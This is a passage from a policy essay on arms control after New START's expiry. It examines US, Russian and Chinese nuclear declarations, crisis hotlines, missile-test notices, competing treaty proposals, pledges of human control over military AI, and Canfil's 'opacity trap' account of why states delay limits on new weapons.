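Leaders who do not need a Senate's approval still have domestic opponents. The Soviet military pressed Khrushchev to resume nuclear testing, and under Gorbachev the head of the General Staff resisted inspections until the political leadership overruled him. Weisiger expects that a Russian official who wanted to revive arms control today would meet resistance from colleagues who would rather withhold it to use in bargaining over Ukraine.

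Weisiger suggests a related explanation for China's reluctance to use its hotline with Washington. The more American officials stress the hotline's importance, the more Beijing can show resolve by leaving a call unanswered. Supporters of arms control in all three capitals have to worry about looking too eager, because the other side may then ask for political concessions in exchange. Officials therefore have a reason to hide their interest in a deal even from governments that share it.

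The American evidence is also harder to apply to states with closed politics. In 1979, anyone could read in a newspaper what Nunn wanted in return for supporting SALT II. Foreign negotiators cannot easily find out who in Beijing or Moscow would have to approve a limit on AI, or what would persuade them. Vaynman's findings on upheaval cover authoritarian states, but a reshuffle inside a secretive leadership may be over before outsiders notice it.

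## What have rival governments been willing to accept so far?

Outsiders rarely learn who in Beijing or Moscow has to approve an agreement, but they can see which agreements those governments accept. In 2026 the United States, Russia and China issued joint statements and opened new lines of communication, but did not agree to numerical limits or inspections. Their refusals are also informative because each government objected to something different.

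### Shared statements

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration's other three points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

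Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, complains that the Shenzhen text is weaker than the 2022 one, which also declared a desire for a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but Kimball says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

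Governments made statements about AI just as easily. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up little by promising this, since AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that a US defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow software that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but that none has formally committed to renouncing it.

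Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other military uses of AI when they met in Shenzhen. The main evidence is an interview that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. He describes the agreement in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation" should start without a human. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which the first version would forbid and the second probably would not.

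China's account was vaguer. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

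China may care as much about who drafts a promise as about what it contains. The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by mid-2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Neither China nor Russia signed it, yet Xi made a similar promise to two American presidents in person.

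### Hotlines and advance warnings

A communication channel commits governments to slightly more than a statement does, because officials have to staff it. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in May 2026 (Kritski and Almeida, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, 2026). They met again in September alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

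Xi then visited Washington, and both governments confirmed that they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report.

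Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a good test case. Chinese banks would want to hear about such a flaw as soon as American banks did, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Governments can therefore agree on a channel for accidents much more easily than on a duty to report discoveries.

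Governments also close these channels easily. Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They also met to discuss nuclear arms control that month, but China declined to hold further talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off strategic talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Because ending contact is a convenient way to show anger, governments may well shut a channel during the crisis it was meant for.

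American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. They are meant to finish a memorandum on the subject, but the Pentagon gave no details of what they had agreed. The United States and Russia had restored high-level military contacts in February, on the day New START expired.

Advance notice of missile tests has outlasted New START. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they test-fire a long-range missile, and name the launch area and the area where it will land. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The 1988 agreement is separate, so New START's expiry did not end it.

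Notices of missile tests have probably lasted because both sides need them even when relations are bad, since a government that mistakes a test for an attack might retaliate. The notices are also easy to check because early-warning satellites already detect launches, including unannounced ones. But they limit nothing, and they reveal little about how many missiles a state has.

China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, but none with the United States. It warned Washington before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024, and it carried out another Pacific test in July 2026. Making such warnings a standing obligation would be a small step and would not require Beijing to reveal the size of its arsenal.

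### Limits without inspectors

In September 2025, Putin made the most concrete offer of this period, proposing that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, points out that he did not offer to resume the data exchanges and notifications that had helped Washington check Russian compliance. His offer also required the United States not to upset the balance of deterrence, particularly by building up its missile defences, according to Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026), which relays Reuters.

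Trump called the offer a good idea, but Washington never took it up. The condition would have been hard to meet, because Trump had ordered the Golden Dome missile shield eight months earlier. It is also unclear whether concessions on missile defence would have been enough, since Albertson says that Russia and China have both rejected past American offers of such restraint.

Russian and American negotiators discussed the treaty's expiry in Abu Dhabi in February 2026. Axios reported they had considered an informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension could only be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Moscow had itself offered a political pledge five months earlier, so his objection may have been more about bargaining than legal form. Russia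 now says the treaty no longer binds it, but that it will stay within the limits under certain conditions.

Each side can abandon this restraint without notice. As with SALT II, satellites can count the launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads is what either side could increase most quickly.

Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that an agreement that ignores China's build-up would leave the United States and its allies less safe. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. In August 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called three-way disarmament talks "neither reasonable nor realistic" because the arsenals were so unequal. In a white paper that November, China repeated that the two largest nuclear powers should make drastic cuts first.

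American officials held talks in Geneva with Russia on 23 February 2026 and planned a similar meeting with China for the next day. Washington wants a new treaty to include China, but China's ambassador in Geneva had already ruled out joining negotiations with the other two, and Beijing wants them to go first. Moscow does not insist on including China, but it will not accept a new treaty that leaves out British and French weapons, which Washington is not seeking to include.

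At Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the demand for American and Russian cuts. His position may have changed, or he may have been polite as the host, but one omission is weak evidence against a position China had put in writing a year earlier. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The American military stockpile is roughly 3,700 warheads, so that cut would leave about 1,700, still more than twice China's total. If Trump reported the Chinese position accurately, Beijing wants a much smaller gap but does not insist on equality.

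By 1996, all three governments had announced a halt to nuclear test explosions, an informal limit they still profess to observe. In 2026 the United States accused China of testing in secret, and officials from the two countries have met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss the charge. They at least have shared evidence, because both can examine data from the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, even if they interpret it differently.

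### Binding rules with checks

Since New START expired, no treaty has let the United States, Russia or China inspect one another's nuclear forces, and none has ever covered AI. Broad multilateral treaties remain, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT. Under the NPT, international inspectors check members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept no equivalent limit on their own arsenals. Albertson expects the agreements on chemical and biological weapons to disappear next unless supporters of arms control change course.

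Members of the NPT meet every five years or so to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The failure didn't end any inspections, because these don't depend on the final document. But it shows how much the number of parties matters. A review conference works by consensus, so almost any of some 190 members can block it, while the Shenzhen declaration needed only three signatures.

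The UN talks on autonomous weapons also require consensus, so any of the states building these weapons can hold up the result. Governments have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate that runs to the end of 2026, over what an international instrument on such weapons might contain. In mid-2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres repeated his call for a ban on "killer robots", but a ban would be nearly impossible to check from outside.

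Britain is trying a smaller forum. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks would be new, since none of the US-Chinese understandings on AI includes any. They are also the part most likely to meet resistance, because Trump said in Shenzhen that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

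### Four ways to replace New START

Woolf compares four paths for the United States: resume negotiations with Russia, bring in China, pause arms control while modernising the American arsenal, or combine contact between leaders with groups of experts. She prefers the last. A full treaty with Russia would restore the most, but the two countries had not agreed on an agenda when the war in Ukraine interrupted their talks in 2022. China is unlikely to join a formal treaty, given its long-standing objections. Under the third path, which the Biden administration considered, the United States would stop pressing for talks and prepare for a world without arms limits.

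Other proposals keep different parts of the old system, and the table compares them with Putin's offer. The last column is based on the general limits of satellite monitoring.

| Proposal | Parties | What it would limit | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's offer | United States, Russia | Launchers and deployed warheads, for one year | Launchers by satellite, warheads poorly |
| Albertson's treaty | United States, Russia | Numbers are not the focus | Whatever inspections and shared data covered |
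| Woolf's preferred path | United States, Russia, China | Nothing at first | Depends on what the expert groups devise |
| The freeze that the Arms Control Association published | These three, Britain and France | Missiles, bombers, and warheads added to them | Missile silos and bombers by satellite, added warheads poorly |

Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits without its inspections, while Albertson wants inspections and information without making numerical limits the goal. Each favors the part of the treaty that his own side values more. Woolf doubts that a pledge on numbers alone would serve American interests if it came without monitoring or slowed the response to China. A treaty centered on exchanging information would leave Washington free to respond to China, which might make Senate approval easier.

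It would be harder to persuade Russia to accept inspections without an arms limit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the savings from a limit make inspections worth their risk, and Russia would be opening its bases without those savings. Any savings would have to come from better information, for example if each side stopped planning for the worst case. The closest precedent is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed overflights but did not limit weapons. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

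On the broader question of who should write proposals, Albertson calls a proposal "substantive" if it comes out of bargaining inside a government over a near-term security problem, with defence officials taking part. An "aspirational" proposal sets a high standard in the hope that other states will feel pressure to meet it. The freeze looks aspirational. It would also lock in China's smaller numbers, and a similar disadvantage was one reason the Soviet Union rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964.

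Woolf's preferred path is the closest to what has happened. The three leaders have met, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that their officials would stay in contact. But Kimball wrote in December that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China, so the expert talks in Woolf's plan are still missing. Charles Schumer, the top Democrat in the US Senate, called the leaders' summit a betrayal.

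### Starting from AI

Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to approach nuclear risks through AI. It argues that traditional nuclear arms control has stalled while concern about military AI has created momentum for cooperation, so agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces might have better prospects than agreements on nuclear weapons or AI alone. The project is looking for measures that Beijing might accept and that could appeal to different leaders in Washington.

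The diplomatic record gives this some support. In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed to a statement on human control of nuclear weapons while China was refusing to continue nuclear arms talks. But the statement did not require China to share any information about its forces. Perry World House thinks the real risks depend on how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines. A measure that covered those routines would require much more of both sides, and neither could see much of the other's routines from outside.

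Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules, and that decisions about whether and how to release a model directly affect the risk. The Arms Control Association, which published the article, summarises their aim as having governments, firms and security experts shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints. Companies belong in such a plan because they know what their models can do, but a promise between an American and a Chinese company would not tell either government what the other's armed forces were building.

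### Why governments wait

States usually limit weapons that at least one of them already has. Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist, attributes this to secrecy, which creates what the title of a 2026 article calls "the opacity trap". *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) sets out the argument with a formal model. A state that is ahead in a new technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. Rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

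Suppose, for illustration, that a lasting lead is worth 100 to the leader, a race in which the rival catches up is worth -50, and an early ban is worth 40. A leader that thinks its lead has an 80 percent chance of lasting expects 70 from continuing the race, so it refuses the ban. If it knew the chance was really 50 percent, it would expect only 25 and would accept. The ban becomes the better option once the chance falls below 60 percent, but secrecy may keep the leader from learning this until both sides have the weapon and a ban means giving it up.

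States have sometimes accepted early limits on weapons. Treaties in the 1970s restricted hostile weather modification and the placing of nuclear weapons on the seabed. Drawing on the cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on new data on early restrictions since 1850, Canfil concludes that such limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted leaders who suspect that their advantage will be short-lived.

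American policy on AI partly fits the argument. Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories must keep their lead. A leader who believes that has little reason to accept limits. Estimates of the gap in models are much smaller, with ChinaTalk putting it at six or seven months, and a leader who relies on them should be more interested in a deal. The gap in models is also unusually easy to see, since companies in both countries release products that outsiders can test. The opacity trap should therefore be weaker for commercial AI than for military systems, which outsiders cannot test.

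Perry World House cites Canfil's article for the claim that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new, but it considers this and similar obstacles real but often overstated. It argues that military organisations absorb AI slowly, so an agreement signed now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years, even if the models change every few months. It also argues that the private sector's role can help, because commercial standards and testing practices are partly public and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

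This is a good reply to the worry that any agreement will soon be out of date, but a less complete one to Canfil's argument that a leading state refuses to sign because it overrates its advantage. Slow absorption may help there too, by giving governments more time to discover a rival's progress before either side depends on the technology. But armed forces absorb the technology in secret, so governments may not learn more in the extra time.

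The reply also works better for some agreements than for others. Armies take years to change who may authorise a nuclear launch, so a rule about that could stay useful through many generations of AI. Military slowness does not protect a limit on training runs, because companies do the training and the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Drone software can change overnight, so a rule on how drones behave might be out of date before negotiators finished writing it.
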